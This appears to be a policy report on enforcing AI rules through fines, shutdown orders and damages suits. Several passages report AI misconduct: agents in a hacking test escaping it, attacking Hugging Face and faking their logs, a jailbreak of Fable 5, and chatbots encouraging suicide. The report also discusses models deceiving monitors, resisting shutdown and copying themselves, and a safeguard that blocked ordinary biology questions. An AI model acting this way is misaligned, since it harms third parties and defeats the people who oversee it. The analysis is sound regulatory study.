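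General laws of this kind avoid the dispute over whether an event meets a technical definition, but they leave a judge to decide what counts as "unfair" or as a nuisance, which can take a long time. Santa Clara County sued paint manufacturers over lead paint under California's nuisance law in 2000, and the case ended in 2019 with a $305 million settlement. Courts elsewhere have read nuisance law more narrowly. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers.

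Other states have also turned to consumer law. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). On 14 October eight more attorneys general sued the company, each in their own state's courts. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that they all allege OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe even though its design endangered children and other vulnerable people. Another group of states demanded information about the Hugging Face attack, which may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

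### Earlier sanctions against AI companies

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, paid fines to three authorities after an accident in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise vehicle. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's early reports to regulators left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the fines followed in 2024.

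| Authority | Date | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | September 2024 | $1,500,000 |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 |
| Total | | $2,112,500 |

All three fines punished Cruise for what it had told or failed to tell the authorities, not for the collision. EU governments likewise paid fines for false budget figures but not for their deficits. The federal road-safety agency was enforcing an order that required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, so its fine is the closest precedent for one under SB 53's reporting rule. Cruise agreed to each fine, so no authority had to defend its decision on appeal. Cruise lost about $3.5 billion in 2023, and the fines together equalled about five hours of those losses.

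In March 2023, a software fault let some ChatGPT users see other people's conversation titles and, in some cases, payment details. That July, South Korea's privacy regulator gave OpenAI its first fine, 3.6 million won (less than $3,000), for failing to report the leak in time.

In December 2024, Italy's privacy regulator announced a much larger fine of €15 million. It found that OpenAI had failed to notify it of the same leak, had trained ChatGPT on personal data without a proper legal basis and had not checked users' ages. OpenAI appealed and said the fine was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the period concerned. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, three years after the leak.

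California's case against Tesla concerned advertising, although crashes involving the company's driver-assistance software had made the issue more urgent. In 2022 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", because drivers still had to watch the road. An administrative judge agreed and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. In December 2025 the department accepted the judge's findings but put the manufacturing suspension on hold and delayed the sales suspension to give Tesla time to change its wording. Tesla did so, and in February 2026 the department announced it would not suspend the licences.

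Tesla changed its advertising in response to the threat, so the case was a partial success for the department. But Tesla kept its licences during the three and a half years between the accusation and the change. American nursing homes avoided losing their contracts in much the same way, by meeting the standards shortly before the deadline.

### Where each sanction stopped

Sorting the cases by the six steps from incident to sanction shows how few reached the end.

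| Case | Possible or actual sanction | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face attack, under SB 53 | Fine for not reporting | Stopped at step 3, when officials decided the attack did not meet the threshold |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex, under SB 53 | Fine for breaking its safety framework | Complaint public (step 2), no public decision at step 3 |
| EU AI Office's requests for information | Fine of up to 3% of turnover | No public decision at step 3 |
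| FTC investigation of AI laboratories | Order, with fines if a company breaks it | No public decision at step 3 |
| OpenAI, California's lawsuit | Court orders and civil penalties | Attorney General alleges violations (step 3), court has not ruled (step 4) |
| OpenAI, data leak, South Korea | 3.6 million won | Ordered (step 4), no known appeal |
| OpenAI, privacy violations, Italy | €15 million | Stopped at step 5, when a court annulled the fine |
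| Tesla, marketing, California | 30-day suspension of licences | Stopped at step 5, when Tesla changed its wording |
| Cruise, crash reports | $2,112,500 in three fines | Passed every step |

These cases cannot provide a success rate for each step, because they exclude incidents that nobody noticed or reported. They were also brought under different laws, and the enforcers could usually settle or decline to act, so the cases are weak evidence of how a regulator would behave if an AI law required it to impose a fine.

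### Maximum fines compared with revenue

Even a fine that passes every step may be too small to affect a large developer's decisions. Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. This is a run rate, which projects recent revenue over a full year, and the figure is uncertain. Taking it as correct, OpenAI earns

$70 billion ÷ 365 ≈ $192 million a day, or about $8 million an hour.

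The table compares this with the maximum penalties in SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, and with a proposed penalty of $20 million a day.

| Penalty | Amount | Share of annual revenue | Time OpenAI needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 0.0014% | 7.5 minutes |
| Proposed daily penalty, one day | $20 million | 0.029% | 2.5 hours |
| Proposed daily penalty, 30 days | $600 million | 0.86% | 3 days |
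| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $2.1 billion | 3% | 11 days |

Suppose a safety check delays a product for a week and costs OpenAI 1% of that week's revenue. At $192 million in revenue a day, the delay costs about $13.4 million. A company that cared only about money would rather pay the maximum SB 53 fine 13 times than accept the delay, even if it were certain to be caught.

A fixed maximum fine is also a much larger share of a smaller company's revenue. For a developer just above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue, 140 times the share that OpenAI would pay. A maximum set as a percentage of revenue would be the same share for both companies.

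The EU figure needs correcting because the law uses turnover in the previous financial year, which can be far below the current run rate for a company growing as fast as OpenAI. If the previous year's turnover were $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million. The proposed daily penalty would reach that amount in 30 days and the full $2.1 billion in 105, but only if the violation lasted that long. The attack on Hugging Face took about two and a half days, so a penalty that stopped when the attack did would be $60 million at most.

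In California's lawsuit, the total penalty depends more on the number of violations than on the maximum for each one. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, or three minutes of OpenAI's revenue. The penalty for 80 violations of SB 53 could reach $80 million, or ten hours of revenue.

But a court can count misleading statements instead of incidents. When California sued Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, a judge counted about 275,000 violations of the state's consumer laws and imposed $1,250 for each. The total was $344 million, which an appeals court reduced to $302 million in 2022. If the judge in the OpenAI case counted the same number of violations against each defendant and imposed the maximum of $2,500 for each, the penalties would total nearly $1.4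 billion, or about a week of OpenAI's revenue.

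## Ordering a model shut down and lifting the order

A developer can pay a fine and keep its model running, so taking a dangerous model offline requires a shutdown order. In the only known case of a government forcing a developer to withdraw a frontier model from all its customers, Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 after an order from the US Commerce Department. Fable 5 stayed off for 19 days. No rule required officials to issue the order, and they were responding to a report that someone had got round the model's safeguards, not to harm the model had caused.

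### The Fable 5 order, day by day

Anthropic released Fable 5 to customers worldwide on 9 June. Mythos 5, available to fewer customers, was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. A week before the release, President Trump had signed an executive order asking developers to let the government test new models' hacking abilities, but participation was voluntary.

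Researchers at Amazon then used Fable 5 to obtain information about how to carry out a cyberattack. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a timeline from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that this led to the government's order. (It also discloses that the company's founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board.)

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order required it to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The Commerce Department used its power over exports, and American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

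CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the department had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. An account does not normally show its user's nationality, and many requests reach a model through another company's software. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*, a less authoritative source, reports that Anthropic could not apply the restriction reliably in real time.

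Anthropic disputed the evidence. It said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the problem only verbally. The company understood the jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) to involve asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration that had found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Before the release, it had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

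This account comes from Anthropic, which wanted the order lifted. But if the letter was as vague as Anthropic said, the company had no written finding to answer and could not know what would satisfy the department. Anthropic argued that requiring every developer to withdraw models over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

On 26 June, after two weeks of negotiation, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for selected government organisations. This version, which had fewer safeguards, was the first to return, and went to users the government trusted. In a letter to the company, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards for security assessments.

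The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added a safeguard against the problem the Amazon researchers found. The safeguard blocks some cybersecurity requests and passes them to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Within days, some users complained that the model now refused basic biology questions and restricted more of their coding work. Anthropic acknowledged that some routine coding tasks would go to the weaker model and said it would try to distinguish misuse from legitimate requests more accurately.

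Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated. It would have struggled to get a quick court ruling, because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the general law under which companies challenge federal agencies. Wilfully violating export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison.

### Two earlier stops

Regulators had stopped AI products before, but only in one country or one state.

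| Stop | What the regulator ordered | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, March 2023 | OpenAI must stop processing Italian users' data | About four weeks | Privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data, and an age check |
| Cruise in California, October 2023 | Suspension of driverless permits | Nearly 14 months | General Motors closed the robotaxi business |
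| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Anthropic must suspend foreign nationals' access | 18 days | A new safeguard and a commitment on security assessments |

On 30 March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The order came ten days after the ChatGPT data leak for which the regulator later fined OpenAI. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. In April the regulator published a list of conditions, most of them due by the end of the month. By 28 April OpenAI had met enough of them for the regulator to let the service return, although it had only promised a full age-verification system, which was due by the end of September.

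The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied how the block affected programmers. In their first paper, in 2023, they found that the output of Italian users of the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for evading internet blocks rose. In a later version with more than 36,000 programmers, they found that experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks without ChatGPT, while less experienced ones produced more and better code. The evidence does not show a large or lasting loss, though few people's work depended on ChatGPT in early 2023.

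California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, 22 days after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. The department said it had received the full video on 13 October, so it took 11 days to act on the most important evidence. The department's regulations come closer to a mandatory shutdown than anything in AI law. Under them, it "shall immediately suspend" a testing permit if a company's practices make that necessary for the safety of people on the road. But the department still decides whether suspension is necessary, and in this case it also relied on rules that made suspension optional.

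The department set no end date for the suspension. Cruise could still test with a human driver in the car, but it had not regained its driverless permits when General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. A temporary order can become permanent in effect if the company runs out of money or gives up before it satisfies the regulator.

### Proposals for a shutdown power

Several proposals would give officials explicit power to stop a frontier model. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that the proposals from California and Congress were not law as of 23 November 2026. Two bills in the House of Representatives contain full legal text, and California has published recommendations for a future bill.

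The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) comes from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would require large developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their models and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists the bill as H.R. 9917, still in committee in late August. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsors the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a much longer bill that would give the Secretary of Commerce a similar power. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it passes them first.

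California's proposal is a change of position for Governor Gavin Newsom. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill* quotes his warning that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". In September 2026 he asked a group of experts to work on what his office's announcement, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), called a "kill switch". He released their recommendations on 18 November. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

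| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | California recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "covered incident" has occurred | A model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent catastrophic threat or serious risk of losing human control |
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | Secretary of Commerce | State officials |
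| Standard of proof | None stated | Preliminary determination at first, then a written finding | "Compelling evidence" |
| Role of the courts | Review after the order | Review only after a final order, except for constitutional claims | Review after the order, with a temporary injunction possible |
| Penalty for refusal | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million a day, and up to 10 years in prison if wilful | No amount in the governor's announcement |
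| How the order ends | No provision | Lapses after 45 or 90 days unless replaced or renewed, and the Secretary must lift it once the risk ends | Officials lift it once the danger has passed |
| Must the official act? | No | No | No |

The Kill Switch Act defines four kinds of covered incident. In the first, the model interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction. In the second, it does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. In the third, it hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring system. In the fourth, it pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended, which the bill calls a loss of control. Events during "red-teaming or other structured testing" do not count. Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its weaknesses.

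A summary from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), describes a power over systems that "could cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower in that the Secretary must find that an incident "has occurred", but broader in that three of the four kinds of incident require no harm. Read literally, the definition could cover a coding assistant that cheats on a programming task, because the assistant is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. Because the definition is so broad, a duty to order a shutdown after every incident would be unworkable.

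The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act before an incident, but requires a much greater danger. It defines a catastrophic risk almost exactly as SB 53 does, with the same thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. The risk must also be "present or impending", which the bill does not define.

The Secretary would normally start with a provisional order, after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If there is no time for that, the Secretary can issue the order first and explain why in writing. The developer then has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and reach a decision within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the model offline for longer, the Secretary needs a final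 order, which requires a written finding that states its factual basis. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding on the facts at that time.

California's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, gives the developer the first chance to contain a dangerous model. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would step in when a company refuses to act. *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, adds that the state would also step in when a company is unable to act. It also reports that developers would have to prepare containment plans with their cloud providers, and that independent experts would regularly test whether a model could resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous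 AI models*, citing Anadolu Agency, gives the standard of proof as "compelling evidence". Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat.

### Where the proposals use "shall"

None of these proposals makes a shutdown mandatory. Under both bills, the Secretary "may" issue an order, and under the plan in the governor's announcement, which Random Length News published, the state would have "authority" to do so. An official who found that every condition for an order was met could still lawfully leave the model running.

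The bills do give officials other duties. Under the Kill Switch Act, once a developer reports that it has complied with an order, the Secretary must verify this by an audit, an inspection or similar means. The Secretary must also report each order to Congress, but does not have to explain a decision not to issue one. Issuing an order is therefore more work than doing nothing. The mine-safety agency kept its list of dangerous mines short for a similar reason.

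The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary decide whether to issue an emergency order against a dangerous model, but imposes duties before and after that decision. The outside organisations that would assess the largest developers must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, "for consideration of an emergency order". If a developer violates an order, or is about to, and the Attorney General sues, the court "shall issue" an injunction or similar order. The Secretary "shall rescind" an order when the model meets the order's criteria or no longer presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

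The Kill Switch Act has no rule for lifting a shutdown order. Such a rule protects developers from officials who keep an order in place because lifting it would look like admitting a mistake. Under the bill, a developer has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington. If the developer needed three months to make its model safe, both deadlines would have passed, and it would have no procedure under the bill for getting the order lifted.

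### Would the orders have stopped the Hugging Face attack?

No official could have used these powers in time to stop the attack on Hugging Face, because it ended on 13 July and nobody connected it with OpenAI until 20 July. A more useful test of the powers is whether an official who knew the facts could have issued an order.

The agents did several things on the AI Kill Switch Act's list. They pursued a goal OpenAI had not set, and they faked parts of their activity logs, which fits the bill's clause on concealment. OpenAI would have relied on the exclusion for testing, since the agents were taking a structured test of their hacking ability. The government could answer that an attack on another company's servers was not part of any test, and that the environment was no longer "controlled" once the agents got out. The argument that the attack was not part of a test is strong against a claim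 of red-teaming, which the bill defines, but weaker against a claim of "other structured testing", which it does not define, so the outcome would be uncertain.

Lieu presented the bill as a response to the incident, but the text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role. The drafters therefore could not have considered a test that turned into a real attack. A short amendment could fix this by ending the exclusion when a model reaches systems outside the test.

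OpenAI could also have argued that the bill didn't cover the unreleased research model that did most of the hacking. The bill covers companies that make a large AI system available to others and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If the revenue test applied to each model separately, it would exempt the research model, but also every new model in its first year on sale, because a new model would have earned nothing the year before. That would defeat the purpose of the bill, so a court would probably apply the test to the company's large models together.

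The proposed FRONTIER Act covers internal use as well as public release, and its emergency section has no exclusion for testing. But the Secretary would have had to find an imminent catastrophic risk. An official might have made a preliminary determination of such a risk while some 700 agents were attacking a company that hosts models for much of the industry. The finding would have been much harder to support after OpenAI stopped work on the research model.

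The bill's reporting rule would probably have made more difference. It requires a report within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred. It counts any "loss of control" of a model as such an incident, whereas SB 53 requires death or injury. The alarm of 27 June might have met that definition. If so, a report would have been due by 30 June, 11 days before the attack began, and the Commerce Department could then have ordered an outside assessment. This assumes that OpenAI's staff would have recognised a loss of control, but at the time they advised that the test could continue.

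Of the three triggers in the California recommendations, the incident best fits "a serious risk of loss of human control." But the recommendations also require that the company has failed to act, and that condition would not have been met once OpenAI understood what had happened, because it then contained the agents itself. During the attack, OpenAI failed to act because it did not know what was happening, and neither did the state. The proposed 48-hour deadline for reporting incidents would help only if the developer had noticed the incident.

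The Kill Switch Act would not have authorised the Fable 5 order, because a jailbreak by researchers is not an incident in which the model escapes control or causes harm. A few minor vulnerabilities would also be poor evidence of an imminent catastrophe under the FRONTIER Act. That bill would forbid any other federal action, including by the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. But the Commerce Department could use export controls again on a different ground, such as keeping a technology from foreign rivals.

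Discretion produced odd results in the summer of 2026. The June order took a model away from all its users after a reported jailbreak with no known victim, while no federal shutdown order is known to have followed an actual break-in by hundreds of agents. OpenAI had already stopped the research model involved in the break-in, and the public could not use it, which partly explains the difference. The Pentagon had quarrelled with Anthropic in February, when the company refused to supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Nothing shows that this influenced the June order, but an official who uses a discretionary power without giving reasons cannot easily rebut the suspicion that it did.

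### Acting before the evidence is complete

The case for ordering first and arguing later rests on speed. The Hugging Face attack lasted about two and a half days, which is less time than a contested hearing usually takes. A simple calculation shows when it is worth acting on weak evidence. Let C be the cost to users of each day without the model, H the daily harm that a shutdown would prevent if the threat is real, and p the probability that it is real. Shutting the model down is worthwhile when

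p × H > C, or p > C / H.

Suppose a shutdown costs users $50 million a day and a real attack would cause $1 billion of damage a day (both figures are invented). An order is justified whenever the chance of a real attack exceeds 5%. If the chance were just above 5%, about 19 out of 20 orders would turn out to be unnecessary, but issuing them would still be the right decision on average. California's "compelling evidence" standard would rule out most of these orders. It protects developers and users from false alarms, but it also delays action in cases where waiting is dangerous.

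The same calculation favours short orders. Investigators learn more each day, so p should soon move towards zero or one. The FRONTIER Act's two stages follow this logic by requiring only a preliminary determination at first and a written finding from the Secretary later. But the first stage is long, at up to 45 days, and no court can review a provisional order until a final one exists, except on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse, the developer never gets ordinary court review. The Fable 5 order lasted 18 days, so a mistaken order of the same length would end before ordinary court review became available.

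Requiring officials to go to court first would catch more mistakes, and it need not take weeks. American federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side if the danger is urgent enough. The order can initially last up to 14 days. If Anthropic's account is right, under such a rule the department would have had to turn a verbal concern into written evidence before a judge would act. California sued OpenAI four months after the attack, but the state spent at least part of that time gathering evidence, so the delay is weak evidence of how fast a court could have moved.

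Requiring a court order could also weaken a mandatory rule, because a judge would have to agree as well as the agency, and judges were among those who avoided mandatory sentences in criminal cases. A legislature could instead let the agency order a brief shutdown on its own and require a judge to approve anything longer than, say, a week. None of the three proposals does this.

### Stopping part of a model

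All three proposals allow measures short of a full shutdown. The Kill Switch Act requires action "proportionate" to the incident, which could mean suspending particular accounts. It also directs the Secretary to consider requiring developers to be able to slow a model down, disable one ability, or move customers to an earlier version. An order under the FRONTIER Act can be limited to particular users or purposes, or to use of the model without specified safeguards.

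A narrow order works only if the developer can carry it out. The Commerce Department restricted one group of users, but Anthropic could not reliably identify them, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic eventually solved the problem by restricting a type of request instead. If it had been able to switch cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 on the first evening, and the department had accepted that, most customers would have kept Fable 5. Developers would therefore need to build and test partial shutdowns in advance, and an agency would need to know which ones exist before it writes an order.

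Partial limits can also be too weak. A model that deceives its monitors might hide the behaviour the limit is meant to stop, and a developer under commercial pressure will tend to propose the mildest measure. The FRONTIER Act extends an order to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, unless the order provides otherwise. Without such a rule, a developer could evade the order by retraining the model slightly and releasing it under a new name.

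When a company publishes a model's weights, other people can run the model on their own machines, beyond the reach of any order to the developer. The Kill Switch Act as written would not affect such models, according to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, which quotes him calling them "a difficult problem". California's report also says that it is hard to disable a model already running on servers outside the developer's control. The same would be true of a model whose weights someone had stolen.

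### Users who depend on the model

The Fable 5 order caused users relatively little disruption because the model had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's other models stayed available. Even so, Greenberg Traurig warned that companies could lose service if their software automatically adopted the newest model, and that they might need to review contracts and data rules before switching to another model. Withdrawing a model that hospitals or banks had built into their work over a year would be much more disruptive. Officials would then have the same reason to hold back as the regulators who let failing nursing homes stay open for the sake of their residents.

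The Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary, when writing the rules on shutdown capability, to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. It also requires a developer that receives an order to tell its users, as far as practicable, how the order affects them. The emergency section of the FRONTIER Act does not require the Secretary to weigh the effect on users, although an order could exempt some of them. Neither bill requires a hospital or bank to keep a second model ready. Customers with a tested replacement would lose less in a shutdown, and an official would have less reason to delay the order to protect them.

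## Making the developer pay damages

Fines and shutdown orders depend on an official who is willing to act, but people injured by an AI system can sue the developer themselves. If they prove their case, the court has to award compensation. Cruise's fines after its robotaxi accident in San Francisco came to about $2.1 million, but it paid the injured pedestrian between $8 million and $12 million, according to press reports in 2024.

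A victim can sue for damages even if prosecutors and regulators decline to act. But the victim has to know about the harm, find a lawyer and prove what caused the harm, and the developer has to have the money to pay.

### Negligence, strict liability and punitive damages

Negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. A developer could be negligent if it released a chatbot without testing how it responds to suicidal users, and the chatbot then encouraged one to kill himself. Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence is the only basis for injury claims that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law.

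Under strict liability, if an AI agent running a water company's pumps flooded a street, the developer would owe the residents compensation even if it had tested the agent thoroughly.

Punitive damages come on top of compensation and punish a defendant who acted maliciously or recklessly. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash in which a car using the company's Autopilot software killed a woman and badly injured her boyfriend. About $43 million was Tesla's share of the compensation, and the other $200 million was punitive.

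### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

The largest group of injury suits against a frontier developer concerns a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people, six of them at the town's secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account the previous June because of violent content but had not told the police, and she later opened a second account.

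By November OpenAI faced 41 suits in a federal court in California, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). The plaintiffs are relatives, survivors, the provincial government and the school district. They say employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the police. OpenAI says the account did not meet its threshold for a referral, which is an imminent and credible risk of serious harm.

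On 18 November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits. It argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech covers conversations with a chatbot. It said it had no duty to warn anyone, because the California rule that one plaintiff relied on applies to licensed psychotherapists. It also argued that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, so the stricter rules on defective products do not apply.

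OpenAI also wants courts in British Columbia to hear the cases, because the witnesses and records are there (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley will hear that request on 17 December. The location could greatly affect how much the families recover. Their lawyers told CityNews that Canadian law caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000, and that relatives of children who were killed usually recover nothing under the province's law (*Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California*, 2026). In California, the lawyers expect to ask a jury for at least $1 billion (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge, B.C. lawsuits filed in California court against OpenAI*). OpenAI earns that much in a little over five days at its reported run rate. Even if the cases stay in California, the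 judge could decide that British Columbia's law governs the damages.

Officials could still drop the provincial government's suit, though the families can continue theirs regardless. The governing party lost an election in the autumn, and the departing attorney general publicly asked the incoming premier to confirm that he would continue the government's case, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026).

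Earlier suits mostly concern chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide. A mother sued Google and Character.AI, a company that offers chatbots with invented personalities, over the death of her 14-year-old son. A federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case in May 2025, and the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle it and four similar ones. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025, and seven more suits followed on one day that November. In response to the Raines, OpenAI said it had tested the model thoroughly before release. No jury is known to have ordered a frontier developer to pay for a death or injury.

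### How few injured people make a claim

The best-known evidence on how often victims claim compensation comes from medicine. The Harvard Medical Practice Study reviewed the records of about 30,000 patients treated in New York hospitals in 1984. The reviewers found 280 patients injured by negligent care, only eight of whom had made a malpractice claim. After weighting the sample to represent the whole state, the study put the claim rate at about 1.5%. Most of the claims in the sample came from patients for whom the reviewers found no negligent injury. The reviewers had only hospital files to work from, so they will have misjudged some cases, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap between injuries and claims.

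Injured people are more likely to seek compensation when they know who hurt them. A national survey by the research organisation RAND, published in 1991, found that about one in ten injured Americans sought compensation from the person or company responsible, but more than four in ten did after car accidents. A driver usually knows which car hit him and that its owner has insurance, while someone harmed by an AI system may not know who is responsible or whether they are insured.

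The system works better once a victim files a claim. In a 2006 study of 1,452 closed malpractice claims, Studdert and colleagues found that 73% of claims for injuries caused by medical error led to payment, compared with 28% of claims that involved no error. If this 73% payment rate and the 1.5% claim rate both applied to the same hospital, it would pay for about one negligent injury in 90. Each payment would have to be about 90 times the victim's loss for the hospital to bear the full cost of its negligence.

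### Where claims against AI developers fail

Some victims never learn that an AI system was involved. For example, OpenAI's agents took over a German website in May 2026. If they copied anyone's personal records, that person might never hear of it.

Other victims know but cannot afford to sue. American injury lawyers typically take about a third of the award and nothing if they lose, so they choose cases with large damages. A case with an even chance of winning $60,000 gives the lawyer an expected fee of $10,000, which would not cover the work of one technical expert. Ramakrishnan points out that experts may also be hard to find, because many who understand frontier models have worked for the developers, own shares in them or need their permission to study the models.

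Causation is often the hardest thing to prove. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI argues that Van Rootselaar's use of the account fell from about 30 messages a day to about three in the months before the attack, and that none of her messages mentioned the school. Plaintiffs suing for negligence must also show that the harm would not have happened without the careless act. In these cases, they must persuade a jury that a call to the police in June 2025 would have prevented a shooting eight months later.

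The defendant usually holds the evidence. OpenAI refused to give British Columbia the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). On 3 December Judge Corley rejected the company's request to keep the conversations sealed. She allowed it to hide only instructions for making weapons and one person's name, and the largely uncensored complaints are due on the public record by 8 December (Infobae, *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT*, 2026). In the Miami case, Tesla said it could not find key crash data, which an expert for the victims later recovered from the car's computer.

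A contract can also keep a victim out of court. OpenAI's terms for American users send most disputes to private arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days. In September 2025 a mother told a US Senate hearing that Character.AI had forced her into arbitration under terms that her son had supposedly accepted at 15 and that limited the company's liability to $100. The company denied offering her that sum. Terms like these do not normally bind people who never used the product, such as most of the Tumbler Ridge victims.

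Many strong cases end in a private settlement. The families who sued Character.AI and Google may have received fair compensation, but the terms are secret, so other victims cannot tell what a similar claim is worth. A settlement also leaves no ruling on whether the developer was at fault. David Eby, then British Columbia's premier, blamed OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation for the latest Tumbler Ridge suits, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). If mediation had succeeded, the public might not have seen the chat records.

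### When the developer cannot pay

Liability stops working as a deterrent once the damage exceeds what the developer owns. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion. If the developer is worth $900 billion, its expected loss is $9 billion either way, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, a jury could decide that the developer took reasonable care because it chose the safer release. If that halved its chance of having to pay, its expected loss would fall to $4.5 billion.

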